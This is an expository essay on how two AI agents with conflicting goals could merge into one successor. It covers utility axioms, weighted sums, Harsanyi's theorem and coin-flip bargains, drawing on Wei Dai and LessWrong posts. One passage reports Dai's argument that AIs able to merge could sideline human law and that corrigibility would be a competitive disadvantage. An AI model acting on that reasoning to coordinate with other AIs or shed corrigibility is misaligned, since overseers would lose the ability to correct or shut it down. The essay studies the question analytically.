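# Merging two AI agents by coin flip: whether the merged agent's objective can be defined

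## What does it mean for two AI agents to merge?

Two AI agents with different goals merge when they put everything they control under one agreed objective. They can jointly build a successor agent and hand their resources over to it, or each can rewrite itself to pursue the same objective. Agents that would otherwise fight, or spend effort guarding against each other, can often both expect to do better by cooperating. But they first have to agree on the merged agent's objective. The usual proposal is to represent each agent's goal as a numerical function and make the successor's objective a weighted sum of the two.

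Suppose one agent cares only about paperclips and another only about staples. The clip agent assigns a value of 1 to any future in which at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and 0 to every other future. The staple agent values staples in the same way. No future satisfies both, because that would take 120% of the universe. Suppose also that in a war each side wins with probability 0.4, and both lose with probability 0.2. Assume that a successor with the resources of both would succeed with probability 0.95 if it pursued clips and 0.94 if it pursued staples, because staples are slightly harder to make.

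### Outcomes, lotteries and utilities

An outcome, in decision theory, is a description of how things turn out that covers everything the agent cares about. For the clip agent that is a single fact, whether clips reach 60%. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so the war above is a lottery: clips with probability 0.4, staples with probability 0.4, neither with probability 0.2. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities:

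EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

For the clip agent, war has an expected utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4. An agent with a utility function prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, so the clip agent prefers a successor devoted to clips (0.95) over war (0.4), and war over a successor devoted to staples (0). Because its utilities are all 0 or 1, its expected utility equals its probability of getting the outcome it wants.

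Most goals have more than two levels, so the levels between the worst and the best need numbers too. The standard method derives these from the agent's preferences between lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must be 3/4.

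The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary, though. We could instead put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, which multiplies each old number by four and adds one, so Bangkok moves from 0.75 to 4. The traveller's choices stay the same. For example, a lottery with a 60% chance of Cardiff and a 40% chance of Amsterdam scores 0.6 on the first scale and 3.4 on the second, below Bangkok on both. Squaring the original numbers would keep the cities in the same order, but the traveller would now choose the lottery over Bangkok, because Bangkok would drop to 0.5625 while the lottery stayed at 0.6. So an agent's preferences fix its utilities except for the unit and the zero point, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit assign different numbers to the same temperatures.

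This matters little for a single agent, but it matters when two agents add their utilities, because they have no common unit. Two travellers can agree on every choice between these holidays, including lotteries, even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives. An observer can't work out from their preferences how many units of one traveller's utility equal one unit of the other's.

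The weighted sum has the form λU₁ + (1−λ)U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are the two agents' utility functions and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the first. Doubling all of the clip agent's utilities changes nothing about the agent, but a weight of 1/3 on clips then has the same effect as a weight of 1/2 did before. The meaning of a weight therefore depends on the arbitrary units in which each agent's utility is measured. Scoring both agents from 0 to 1, as in the example here, is a convention and does not mean that the clip agent wants clips as much as the staple agent wants staples.

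### The axioms behind a utility function

The classic argument that an agent has a utility function comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1944, they started from preferences between lotteries, without assigning numbers to them, and asked what conditions those preferences must meet for a utility function to represent them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) states their four axioms in modern form.

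Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the agent ranks lottery A at least as high as lottery B, and B at least as high as lottery C, then it ranks A at least as high as C.

Continuity requires that whenever an agent ranks one lottery between two others, some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good as the middle one. For the traveller, a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam is exactly as good as Bangkok. An agent that refused to take any risk of Amsterdam, however small, to get Cardiff instead of Bangkok would violate the axiom.

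Independence requires that an agent's preference between two options stay the same when the same third lottery is mixed into both. A traveller who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam must also prefer "Bangkok on heads, Cardiff on tails" to "Amsterdam on heads, Cardiff on tails", since tails means Cardiff either way.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists a fifth condition, reduction, which other presentations build into their notation. Some gambles have further gambles as prizes. Reduction requires the agent to be indifferent between two such gambles if they lead to the same outcomes with the same overall probabilities, however many stages each one has.

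Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets these conditions if and only if it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, which assigns one number to each outcome. They also proved that this function is unique apart from its unit and its zero point.

The theorem applies only to agents that meet its axioms, and whether any particular human or AI system does is an empirical question. It leaves open what the utility numbers represent. Some philosophers hold that utility measures a real quantity, such as strength of desire; others regard it as a convenient summary of preferences. On the second view, an agent can have a utility function even if nothing in its workings represents one. The theorem also covers only lotteries whose probabilities are given. Extending it to agents that must estimate the probabilities themselves requires further axioms, such as those Frank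 Ramsey and Leonard Savage supplied.

Showing that a rational agent *ought* to meet the axioms also takes a separate argument. The best-known one is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and starts with C. It pays a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C, so it ends up with C again but three pence poorer. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that this simple version of the argument fails because an agent that foresees the whole series of offers will stop after the first swap. But a rearranged series still costs even a far-sighted agent a penny that it could have kept. The textbook extends the point by showing that almost all preferences that violate the axioms can lead an agent to a plan that is worse than another it could have followed.

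Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. In a puzzle due to the economist Maurice Allais, an urn holds 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue. One bet pays £1000 on green or blue, and the other pays £1200 on green only. Neither pays anything on red. Many people take the £1200 bet. Suppose red now pays £1000 under both bets and the other prizes stay the same. The first bet becomes a certain £1000, and many of the same people switch to it. Only the prize on red has changed, and it is the same for both bets in each pair, so by independence it should not affect the choice. No assignment of utilities to sums of money reproduces the switch. The textbook does not call these people irrational, because a desire for predictability is coherent. There is therefore a respectable case that an agent can violate independence without making a mistake, which matters when a merger settles things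 by chance.

### "Trade or merge?"

The proposal to merge AI agents by combining their utility functions goes back at least to 16 July 2008, when the cryptographer Wei Dai posted it to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence and its consequences. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, began with two companies that could both gain by cooperating. They can trade, but then they must pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of those costs but raises what economists call agency costs, which arise because the people who run the larger firm have aims of their own and the owners have to keep paying to hold them in check.

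Dai argued that two AIs face the same choice but have more reason to merge. They can create a third AI that optimises a weighted average of their two utility functions and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. While a firm has to supervise its managers for as long as it exists, the two AIs need to check only once, during the new AI's construction, that it will pursue the agreed function. After that, nobody inside the merged entity has private aims, so the agency costs disappear.

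Much depends on that check. Dai thought it much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running, a problem Dai had raised on the same list two days earlier under the title "prove your source code", according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. The post doesn't show that it is easier, but the claim is plausible, because an existing agent can display one program and run another, whereas two agents that assemble a machine together can each inspect every part as it goes in. Both sides still have to trust the tools they build with, and each has to be sure that the other really hands everything over at the end.

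Dai added that, if the analysis is right, any society of AIs may end up merging voluntarily into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals. The singleton would maximise a weighted average of all the original utility functions.

Dai also considered minds that cannot merge in this way but can modify themselves. A group of them could agree that each will rewrite itself to maximise the same combined function. The group should then pursue that function just as well as a jointly built successor would, because every member has the same goal. But the original agents still exist and keep their own resources, so each has to verify that the others have really changed, which involves the harder problem of inspecting an agent that already exists. Dai suggested using a trusted third party for this, but recognised that when only two merged groups are left, nobody remains to fill that role. The clip agent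 and the staple agent are in that position from the start, so a jointly built successor is the more natural route for them.

Dai acknowledged that the argument may seem to assume that an intelligence is only an optimisation process, a view Dai had previously argued against. Some goals, such as answering certain philosophical questions, do not fit that view, but Dai replied that once an agent has satisfied them, its work on its remaining goals may still count as optimisation. In a parenthetical note for decision theorists, Dai also extended the averaging to beliefs, so that the merged agent would combine the two agents' priors (the probabilities they start out with) as well as their utilities.

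In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai described two ways that AI mergers could affect people. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that advanced machines would use law to keep the peace among themselves, and that the same law would protect human property. Dai answered that machines able to merge would not need law for this purpose, so preserving human legal institutions for their use would probably achieve little. Dai also argued that a corrigible AI, which lets a human shut it down or change how it works, could apparently not merge with an AI that is not corrigible or is corrigible in a different way. If merging confers a large advantage, corrigibility would then be a competitive disadvantage. Both points depend on the premise that mergers between AIs will require few resources, which Dai presented as likely and put to readers as a question.

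### What the two agents can reach

Each thing the clip agent and the staple agent might do gives a pair of expected utilities, one for each of them.

| Option | Clip agent | Staple agent |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Successor that pursues clips | 0.95 | 0 |
| Successor that pursues staples | 0 | 0.94 |
| Successor that makes half the universe clips and half staples | 0 | 0 |

On a graph with the clip agent's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the staple agent's on the vertical axis, war is the point (0.4, 0.4). The two single-minded successors lie far out on the axes, one on each. The even split is at the origin, because neither item reaches its 60% threshold.

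War also determines the disagreement point, the pair of expected utilities that the agents get if they do not merge. These utilities set the minimum for any deal, since an agent that expects 0.4 from fighting has no reason to accept less.

An option is Pareto optimal if no available alternative makes one agent better off without making the other worse off. The even split is not Pareto optimal, since war is better for both agents. Each single-minded successor is Pareto optimal, because any other option is worse for the agent that successor favors. War is wasteful, but it is also Pareto optimal, because every option in the table that gives one agent more than 0.4 gives the other 0. The Pareto frontier is the set of all Pareto optimal pairs that the two agents can reach together. With these four options, it consists of three separate points, one for each single-minded successor and one for war.

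However, the frontier depends on which options are available, and war would no longer be on it if a single new option gave both agents more than 0.4. Averaging the two utility functions does not obviously provide such an option, and in September 2008, less than two months after proposing the weighted sum, Dai was arguing against it. A coin flip does provide one if the agents build their successor, toss a fair coin, and have the successor pursue clips on heads and staples on tails. Each agent then has a little under an even chance of getting everything it wants, which is better than its chances in a war.

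Both agents can accept that bargain, but it is unclear what the successor maximises. Before the toss it is not committed to either clips or staples, and afterwards it pursues one and ignores the other. If an agent's objective is a utility function, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms imply, then a single rule for scoring outcomes should explain the successor's behaviour both before and after the toss.

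## Why might both agents refuse a successor that maximises a weighted sum of their goals?

Two agents can each be rational by the standards of decision theory and still refuse to merge into a third agent that is rational by the same standards. Dai (2008) argued for this in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, using the clip agent and the staple agent. Whatever weights the successor gives their goals, exactly one of the two agents objects.

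The two agents can't both succeed, but their conflict is not zero-sum, because a war could ruin them both. Suppose they consider a successor that maximises the unweighted sum of their utilities.

Such a successor scores 1 for a universe of clips and 1 for a universe of staples, so it pursues whichever it is more likely to achieve. Its chance of success is 0.95 with clips and 0.94 with staples, so it makes clips and no staples, even though the chances differ by only one percentage point. One commenter on the argument compared this to a first-past-the-post election, in which minorities win no seats.

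If the agents know these probabilities before they merge, the staple agent can calculate that the merger would give it 0 and a war would give it 0.4, so it refuses.

The refusal depends on the agents knowing the probabilities. Suppose instead that they know only that one item will turn out slightly easier to make than the other, and that each item is equally likely to be the easier one. The successor will find out which it is and then succeed in making it with probability 0.95. Before the merger, each agent therefore has a 0.475 chance of getting its item made, which is better than war, so both would agree to merge. In Dai's example, the staple agent refuses because it already knows when it decides that it would lose from the merger.

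What would both agents accept? Dai's answer was a merger that gives each of them a probability of success close to 50%. A successor that preferred such a gamble would have to value a 50/50 chance of clips or staples more highly than clips for certain, and also more highly than staples for certain. No utility function allows that. If A and B are two outcomes and the successor gets A with probability p, then

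EU(mixture) = pU(A) + (1−p)U(B)

The expected utility of a coin flip between A and B is an average of U(A) and U(B), so it can't be larger than both. A successor that assigned 10 to clips and 8 to staples would assign 9 to a fair coin flip between them, so it would skip the flip and make clips.

Dai concluded that the two agents might agree only to a successor that is "irrational" by the standard definition, and that the definition therefore needs widening. On this view, decision theory has always been a theory of individuals, but an AI may have to act for a group, either because it came from a merger or because it was built to serve a whole society.

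### Would a different weight help?

A sum with equal weights is only one of the weighted sums available. If equal weights lead to clips by such a narrow margin, the staple agent could ask for slightly more weight on staples. For any weight λ on the clip agent's utility, the successor compares these scores:

- pursue clips: 0.95λ
- pursue staples: 0.94(1−λ)
- do what a war would do: 0.4λ + 0.4(1−λ) = 0.4

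The scores for clips and staples are equal when 0.95λ = 0.94(1−λ), which gives λ = 0.94/1.89, or about 0.497. The successor pursues clips if the weight λ is above that value and staples if it is below.

| Weight on clips (λ) | Score for clips | Score for staples | Successor pursues | Clip agent gets | Staple agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.285 | 0.658 | staples | 0 | 0.94 |
| 0.49 | 0.466 | 0.479 | staples | 0 | 0.94 |
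| 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.470 | clips | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.665 | 0.282 | clips | 0.95 | 0 |

As the weight λ rises from 0 to 1, the agents' payoffs stay at (0, 0.94) until λ reaches 0.497 and then jump to (0.95, 0). Raising λ from 0.30 to 0.49, for example, gains the clip agent nothing. In choosing λ, the agents are therefore negotiating over which of them gets the whole universe, and the one that loses would prefer war.

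The successor never prefers war, because war always scores 0.4 on its objective and its best available option scores at least 0.472, whatever the weight. By that objective, one agent's gain from the merger outweighs the other's loss. But the successor doesn't exist yet when the agents decide whether to build it, and each agent considers only its own expected utility.

The agents' utility functions step from 0 to 1 when an item reaches 60% of the universe. A step like this can occur without a sudden change in payoffs like the one in the table, and payoffs can change suddenly without such a step. Suppose each agent needed only 40% of the universe, and the successor could meet both targets as reliably as it could meet one. Each utility function would still step from 0 to 1, now at 40%, but the successor would satisfy both agents at every weight between 0 and 1, so the payoffs would never jump.

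Suppose instead that each agent's utility is the square of its share of the universe, a smooth function with no step. An even split is then worth only 0.25 to each agent, while the whole universe is worth 1 to the agent that gets it. With equal weights, the successor scores 0.25 for the even split and 0.5 for giving everything to one side, so it gives everything to one side. Which side it chooses still flips when λ passes 0.5. The outcome depends on how much a compromise is worth to each agent compared with a gamble on getting everything, and a step at 60% is an extreme case in which compromise is worthless.

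### Why close to 50%?

Readers have asked why an agent should hold out for a chance close to 50%. An agent won't accept less than its expected utility from war, which is 0.4 in the running example. If the clip agent were stronger and would win a war with probability 0.7, and the staple agent with probability 0.2, the clip agent would insist on more than 0.7 and the staple agent would accept anything above 0.2. "Close to 50%" is about right for two equally strong agents whose wars seldom ruin both, since each would win nearly half the time. Dai may have had such a pair in mind, but doesn't mention relative strength in the message.

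One commenter tried to derive the 50% figure in another way, but confused the probability that the successor will choose a goal with the probability that the goal will succeed once chosen. The commenter reasoned that an agent with a 30% chance of success before the merger needs slightly more than a 30% chance that the successor will choose its goal. The successor chooses a goal only if that goal is the more likely to succeed, which the commenter took to mean a chance above 50%. But if the successor is sure to succeed at whatever it chooses, an agent whose goal has a 30% chance of being chosen has a 30% chance of success, and it should compare that 30% with its chance of success in a war.

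The argument for refusal doesn't depend on the 50% figure. A weighted sum gives one agent 0, so that agent refuses unless it is certain to lose a war.

### When a weighted sum does give a compromise

Whether both agents refuse depends on how they value an intermediate share of the universe. If we ignore the small risk that the successor fails, a share s becomes clips and the rest becomes staples.

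Suppose first that each agent's utility is the square root of its share. The first quarter of the universe is then worth 0.5 to an agent, and the other three quarters together are worth only another 0.5. The successor maximises λ√s + (1−λ)√(1−s), and a little calculus puts the best share at

s = λ² / (λ² + (1−λ)²)

Equal weights give an even split, which is worth √0.5, or about 0.707, to each agent, much better than a war it wins with probability 0.4. A weight of 0.6 on clips gives the clip agent about 69% of the universe, and the staple agent still does well with the rest. Both agents prefer the merger to war at any weight from about 0.31 to 0.69, so they have a wide range of weights to bargain over. A small change in the weight only slightly changes what each one gets.

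If each agent's utility is its share of the universe, s for the agent that wants clips and 1−s for the other, equal weights give every split a score of 0.5. The successor is then indifferent between dividing the universe evenly and turning all of it into clips. If the clip agent's weight is 0.51, the successor makes only clips.

With the 60% thresholds, the successor scores λ for a universe with enough clips, 1−λ for a universe with enough staples and 0 for anything in between. It won't choose a compromise at any value of λ, because neither agent values one.

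| How an agent values its share | Even split is worth | Equal weights give | A weight of 0.6 on clips gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.707 to each | the even split | 69% clips, worth 0.83 and 0.55 |
| Linear | 0.5 to each | a tie between all splits | all clips, worth 1 and 0 |
| Threshold at 60% | 0 to each | a tie between the two extremes | at least 60% clips, worth 1 and 0 |

On a graph with one agent's utility on each axis, the square-root payoffs form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin, and the successor's choice moves along it as λ changes. The linear payoffs form a straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The threshold payoffs are three isolated points, (1, 0), (0, 1) and the origin, and only the first two are on the Pareto frontier.

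These shapes also describe the agents' attitudes to risk. An agent with square-root utility prefers half the universe for certain (0.707) to a fair coin flip for all of it (0.5), and an agent with linear utility is indifferent. An agent with a 60% threshold prefers the coin flip, since half the universe is useless to it. Many mergers are therefore unaffected by Dai's objection, which applies only to agents that would rather gamble than share and can do neither under the weighted sum.

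### Every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum

A mathematical result seems to contradict this. Under mild conditions, any option that is Pareto optimal for a group of agents maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. A fair coin flip between clips and staples is Pareto optimal in the running example, so there should be a weight at which the successor would choose it.

The result is established in economics, but discussions of AI mergers associate it with the researcher Stuart Armstrong. His *In the Pareto-optimised crowd, be sure to know your place* (2011) advises two players who are about to bargain, and who don't yet know the rules of the game, to agree beforehand on a number θ that sets the relative worth of their utilities. They should then maximise u₁ + θu₂, which is the same as using a weight λ with θ = (1−λ)/λ.

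The case for a fixed rate is strongest when agents deal with each other repeatedly or in groups. Armstrong considered three players who meet in pairs (1 with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 1), with each pair agreeing on its own rate. If the frontiers are smooth curves, the three results combined are Pareto optimal only if the three rates multiply to 1, as the exchange rates from pounds to dollars, dollars to euros and euros to pounds should. If they don't, all three players could gain by shifting each game's result a little. In *Gains from trade*, Armstrong went on to recommend that agents who meet, especially if they expect to meet again, put their utility functions on a fixed common scale and add them.

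The general theorem appears in a post by a writer on the forum LessWrong who uses the name Nisan. Nisan (2013), in *A fungibility theorem*, had in mind one person torn between several values, such as their own welfare, their family's and the survival of civilisation, but the mathematics is the same for several agents. A policy here is a complete plan, which specifies how to act after every possible series of observations. Let v₁, …, vₙ be functions that give the expected utility of each policy to each agent. Suppose also that for any two policies p and q, and any probability a, there is a policy r such that, for every agent i,

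vᵢ(r) = a·vᵢ(p) + (1−a)·vᵢ(q)

Then every Pareto optimal policy maximises the sum c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ for some non-negative constants c₁, …, cₙ that are not all zero.

Nisan satisfied the condition on r with mixed policies, in which the agent picks p with probability a and q otherwise, then follows the one it picked. As the discussion below the post showed, this requires a source of randomness that none of the agents cares about. If an agent valued the coin flip for its own sake, a mixture of p and q could be worth more to it than the average of their values.

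For two agents, a drawing nearly proves the theorem. Each policy is a point on a graph of the two agents' expected utilities. Since the agents can mix any two policies, they can also reach every point on the line segment between them, so the reachable region has no dents. If P is a Pareto optimal point, the points that are better than P for both agents fill the quarter of the plane above and to the right of it, and the agents can't reach any of them. By the separating hyperplane theorem, you can always draw a straight line between two regions that have no dents and don't overlap, and here the line passes through P.

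The line through P can't slope upwards, because it would then cut into the quarter-plane it has to avoid. It must slope downwards or, in special cases, be horizontal or vertical. Any such line has an equation of the form λu₁ + (1−λ)u₂ = k, with λ between 0 and 1. Every reachable point lies on the line or below it, so no policy has a higher weighted sum than P.

In the special cases, one of the weights is zero. When a commenter pressed Armstrong on this, he agreed that if the reachable outcomes form a perfect circle, a player can get everything it wants only when the other player's weight is zero. For example, the square-root agents' frontier is part of a circle, so the clip agent gets the entire universe only at λ = 1.

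The theorem fails without mixed policies, as the running example shows. If the agents can't randomise, they can reach only the four points in the earlier table of options, and war is Pareto optimal. Yet no choice of weights makes war the highest-scoring option, because it always scores 0.4 and at least one of the single-minded successors scores 0.472 or more. If the agents can randomise, they can reach every point in a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0.95, 0) and (0, 0.94). War lies inside this triangle, so it is no longer Pareto optimal, and the Pareto frontier is the sloping edge between the two single-minded successors.

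A fair coin flip between the successors is the point (0.475, 0.47), halfway along that edge. The separating line through this point is the edge itself, which corresponds to λ = 0.94/1.89. The coin flip therefore maximises the weighted sum at this weight, where clips and staples tie.

Critics of the theorem have also questioned whether Pareto optimality is always worth having. One commenter imagined a person who needs both food and water and must choose between 1000 units of one and 100 units of each. Someone who maximised a weighted sum of food and water would take the 1000 units and die in about a day, whereas 100 units of each would have kept them alive for about a hundred days. Others replied that the person's goal is to survive, and that food and water are only means to it. This seems right, but the same reply doesn't work for the merging agents. The clip agent wants only clips, and not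 as a means to some goal it shares with the staple agent, so no better description of the two goals would reveal a common one for the successor to adopt.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Economists more often justify weighted sums with a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns a group of individuals and an observer who ranks lotteries on behalf of all of them. The theorem assumes that each individual's preferences satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, that the observer's preferences do too, and that the observer respects unanimity. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Harsanyi's version of this last premise was that if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer.

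The observer's utility function is therefore a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. The theorem applies widely. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, starts from any set of two or more alternatives and all the lotteries over them.

The proof uses the fact that the observer must be indifferent between two lotteries that give every individual the same expected utilities. The observer's valuation of a lottery can therefore depend only on those expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages the individuals' expected utilities and the observer's in the same proportion. A function that preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

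The premise about indifference allows the weights to have any sign. An observer who ranked lotteries in the opposite order to what everyone wanted would still be indifferent whenever they all were. Also requiring the observer to prefer whatever every individual prefers rules out such observers.

The theorem is almost trivial in the running example. Only three kinds of outcome matter to either agent: enough clips, enough staples, or neither. If the successor assigns utility 0 to neither, a to clips and b to staples, its utility function is aU₁ + bU₂. So any successor with a utility function that depends only on these outcomes maximises a weighted sum. If both weights are positive, it pursues clips when 0.95a is larger than 0.94b, and staples when 0.94b is larger.

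Harsanyi's theorem and the one that Armstrong and Nisan discussed start from different assumptions, though they are easy to confuse. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, a paper about machines that act for several people, attributes the result about Pareto optimal policies to Harsanyi, with the added condition that the people share the same prior. Harsanyi assumed that the group's choices already fit a utility function and derived its form, a weighted sum with one set of weights that ranks every possible lottery. The theorem that Armstrong and Nisan discussed doesn't assume that the group has a utility function. It shows that for any Pareto optimal policy in a given set of options, there are weights for which no other policy in the set scores higher. With different options the weights may have to change, which some commenters thought undermined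 the theorem's use as an argument for maximising a weighted sum.

Two recent papers relax Harsanyi's premises and still arrive at weighted sums or something close to them. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, allowed the group to violate the unanimity conditions by up to a fixed amount and proved that the group's utility function then differs from some weighted sum by at most half of that amount. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, considered individuals who can't always decide between two lotteries, and represented each by a set of utility functions. Under a unanimity principle that covers such cases, for every combination of the individuals' utility functions, the group has a utility function that is a weighted sum of them. Neither extension helps the clip agent and the staple agent much. Each agent has a single,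 complete utility function, so allowing for indecision changes nothing. And if the successor has a utility function, however far from a weighted sum, it still can't rank a coin flip above both of its outcomes.

Harsanyi's premises also don't require the agents to consent to the successor. They require it to share the agents' preference between two options when the agents agree, but the clip agent prefers clips to war, while the staple agent prefers war. A successor that makes clips therefore satisfies every premise while giving the staple agent less than it could have had by fighting.

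This gap matters less when nobody can refuse. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applied the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have a powerful AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. The post advised designers who want to add a term for equality to the AI's objective to drop the term and keep the axioms. That may be good advice for someone building an AI on behalf of people who have no say in it. But when two agents each control half of the resources, either can prevent the successor from being built.

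### What a tie leaves undecided

The weighted sum could still work only at the exact weight where the coin flip maximises it. The agents could build a successor with λ = 0.94/1.89 and expect it to flip a fair coin.

At that weight, however, a fair coin flip scores about 0.4725, and so does every other point on the edge of the triangle. The successor is indifferent between flipping a fair coin, flipping one that favours clips 99 times out of 100, and making clips without a flip. The theorem guarantees that nothing scores higher than the agreed mixture, but the agents also need everything else to score lower before they can rely on the successor's objective to make it keep the bargain, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

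The square-root agents don't have this problem. Their frontier is curved, so each separating line touches it at only one point. With equal weights, the even split scores 0.707 and a 60:40 split scores 0.704, so the successor has a slight reason to stick to the even split. Armstrong's proof about the three players assumes curved frontiers for this reason, and he noted that straight segments need an extra rule to break ties. The whole frontier is a straight segment in the merger of the clip agent and the staple agent.

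The agents could tell the successor to flip a fair coin whenever its options tie. But the weighted sum would then have no influence on the choice between clips and staples, which is the only thing the agents disagree about.

The rule would also be fragile, because it applies only while the tie is exact. Suppose the successor learns after the merger that its chance of success with staples is 0.941, not 0.940. Staples now score 0.4730 against 0.4725 for clips, so the successor makes staples without flipping the coin. If the chance had turned out slightly below 0.940, the successor would have made clips. The agents can't prevent this by choosing λ more carefully in advance, since they don't know what the successor will learn.

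So the agents can describe the bargain they want as the maximum of a weighted sum, but they can't get it by building a successor that maximises that sum and leaving it to choose. Dai took this to mean that the successor must prefer the gamble to either of its results. More simply, the agents could toss the coin themselves before building the successor, and then build one that wants only clips or only staples.

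## What does a coin flip add, and how are its odds set?

One reader of Dai's example suggested that the two agents give up their power first and then let chance decide which goal survives. The procedure is short:

1. Both agents hand everything they control to a construction process that neither can steer alone.
2. They flip a coin that both of them trust.
3. The process builds a successor with the clip agent's utility function on heads and the staple agent's on tails.

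With a fair coin, the clip agent gets 0.475 and the staple agent 0.47, so both prefer this to war.

The handover has to come before the flip. If the agents flipped first, the loser would still hold its resources and would have to choose between a certain 0 and a 0.4 chance of winning a war. (Making the coin trustworthy and holding the loser to the result are engineering problems of their own.)

If the coin is flipped before the successor is built, none of the three agents has to prefer the flip to both of its possible results. Dai thought the successor would have to. Each of the two original agents ranks the flip below a successor devoted to its own item and above one devoted to the other's, as an agent with a utility function must. The successor never evaluates the flip, because the coin has already landed by the time it exists.

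### Drawing the weight at random

The LessWrong writer cousin_it has proposed a more general version, in which the agents bargain over a probability distribution for λ, the weight on the clip agent's utility, rather than over a single value. They then draw a value from that distribution and build a successor that maximises the weighted sum with that value. The fair coin is the special case in which λ is equally likely to be 1 or 0.

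In the running example, the successor pursues clips whenever λ is above about 0.497, so only the probability of λ exceeding that value matters. A coin that sets λ to 0.9 or 0.1 has the same effect as one that sets it to 1 or 0. The agents could even draw λ uniformly between 0 and 1. It would then exceed 0.497 with probability 0.503, and the two agents would get about 0.478 and 0.468, which is also better for both than war.

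The two agents should draw the successor's weight only once. A successor that redrew its weight every morning would spend about half its time on each item and would probably not reach 60% of either.

The distribution can also put all its probability on a single weight, which is the same as the original proposal of a fixed weighted sum. So the agents can decide how much randomness their particular conflict needs, without choosing between the two proposals in general.

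### When a coin wastes value

Some agents don't need a coin flip to merge. If we set aside the small risk that the successor fails, we can compare an even split of the universe with a fair coin flip for all of it.

| Value of a share s | Even split gives each agent | Fair coin gives each agent |
|---|---|---|
| √s | 0.707 | 0.5 |
| s | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| s² | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 if s is at least 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

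Agents with square-root utility lose almost 30% of their expected utility if they flip a coin for everything. They lose less if they draw λ uniformly from 0 to 1, because many of the draws lead to a reasonably balanced division. Each agent's expected utility is then about 0.623. They do best if they fix λ at 1/2.

Agents with linear utility value a coin flip as much as the even split, and the flip doesn't depend on how an indifferent successor breaks ties.

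A coin can also be wasteful because it ignores how hard each item is to make. Suppose the clip agent and the staple agent know that one item will turn out to be easy to make, with a success probability of 0.95, and the other hard, with a success probability of 0.55. Each item is equally likely to be the easy one. If they flip a fair coin now, each agent has a 0.5 chance that the successor pursues its item and then an average success probability of 0.75. Its overall chance of success is 0.375, which is worse than war. A successor that weighted both items equally would make whichever proved easy, giving each agent a 0.475 chance.

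Here the agents' shared ignorance does the work of the coin, and does it better, since the successor never attempts the hard item.

### Reaching every point on the frontier

cousin_it also described how merging agents could reach any point on the Pareto frontier, by adding one tool at a time:

1. Give the successor a weighted sum. This is enough for corners and for points along a curve, where a single option scores highest.
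2. Give the successor a list of objectives in order of priority, such as "maximise U₁ + U₂, and if several options tie, maximise U₁". This reaches some points at the ends of flat stretches.
3. Choose at random which of these objectives the successor gets. This reaches the rest of the flat stretches.

A reply questioned whether the tie-breaking step is necessary, since weighted sums already reach the corners of a polygon, and every point on a side is a mixture of the corners at its ends. The reply is right about the clip agent and the staple agent, because their frontier is a single straight edge and a coin with the right odds reaches any point on it. It is also right whenever the agents choose among finitely many plans, because the points they can reach by mixing those plans form a polygon, or its higher-dimensional equivalent if there are more than two agents.

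cousin_it had in mind a frontier that changes smoothly from flat to curved. Suppose that two other agents can reach any point on or below the following frontier, where x is the first agent's expected utility and y is the second's. Neither x nor y can be negative.

- For x between 0 and 1, y = 2 − x.
- For x above 1, y = 1 − t − t², where t = x − 1.

The slope is −1 on the straight part and −1 − 2t on the curved part, so the two parts meet at (1, 1) without a corner.

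The agents' utilities add to 2 on the straight part and to 2 − t² on the curved part. A successor that weights the agents equally is therefore indifferent among all the points from (0, 2) to (1, 1). With any other weights, it chooses differently.

| Weight on the first agent | What the successor chooses |
|---|---|
| 0.499 | (0, 2) |
| 0.5 | any point from (0, 2) to (1, 1) |
| 0.501 | (1.002, 0.998) |
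| 0.51 | (1.020, 0.979) |

So no weight picks (1, 1) uniquely, and a coin doesn't help either. No reachable point has a sum above 2, so a mixture that averages to (1, 1) can only contain points whose sum is exactly 2. These all lie on the straight part, where the first agent gets at most 1. For the first agent to average 1, every point in the mixture has to be (1, 1).

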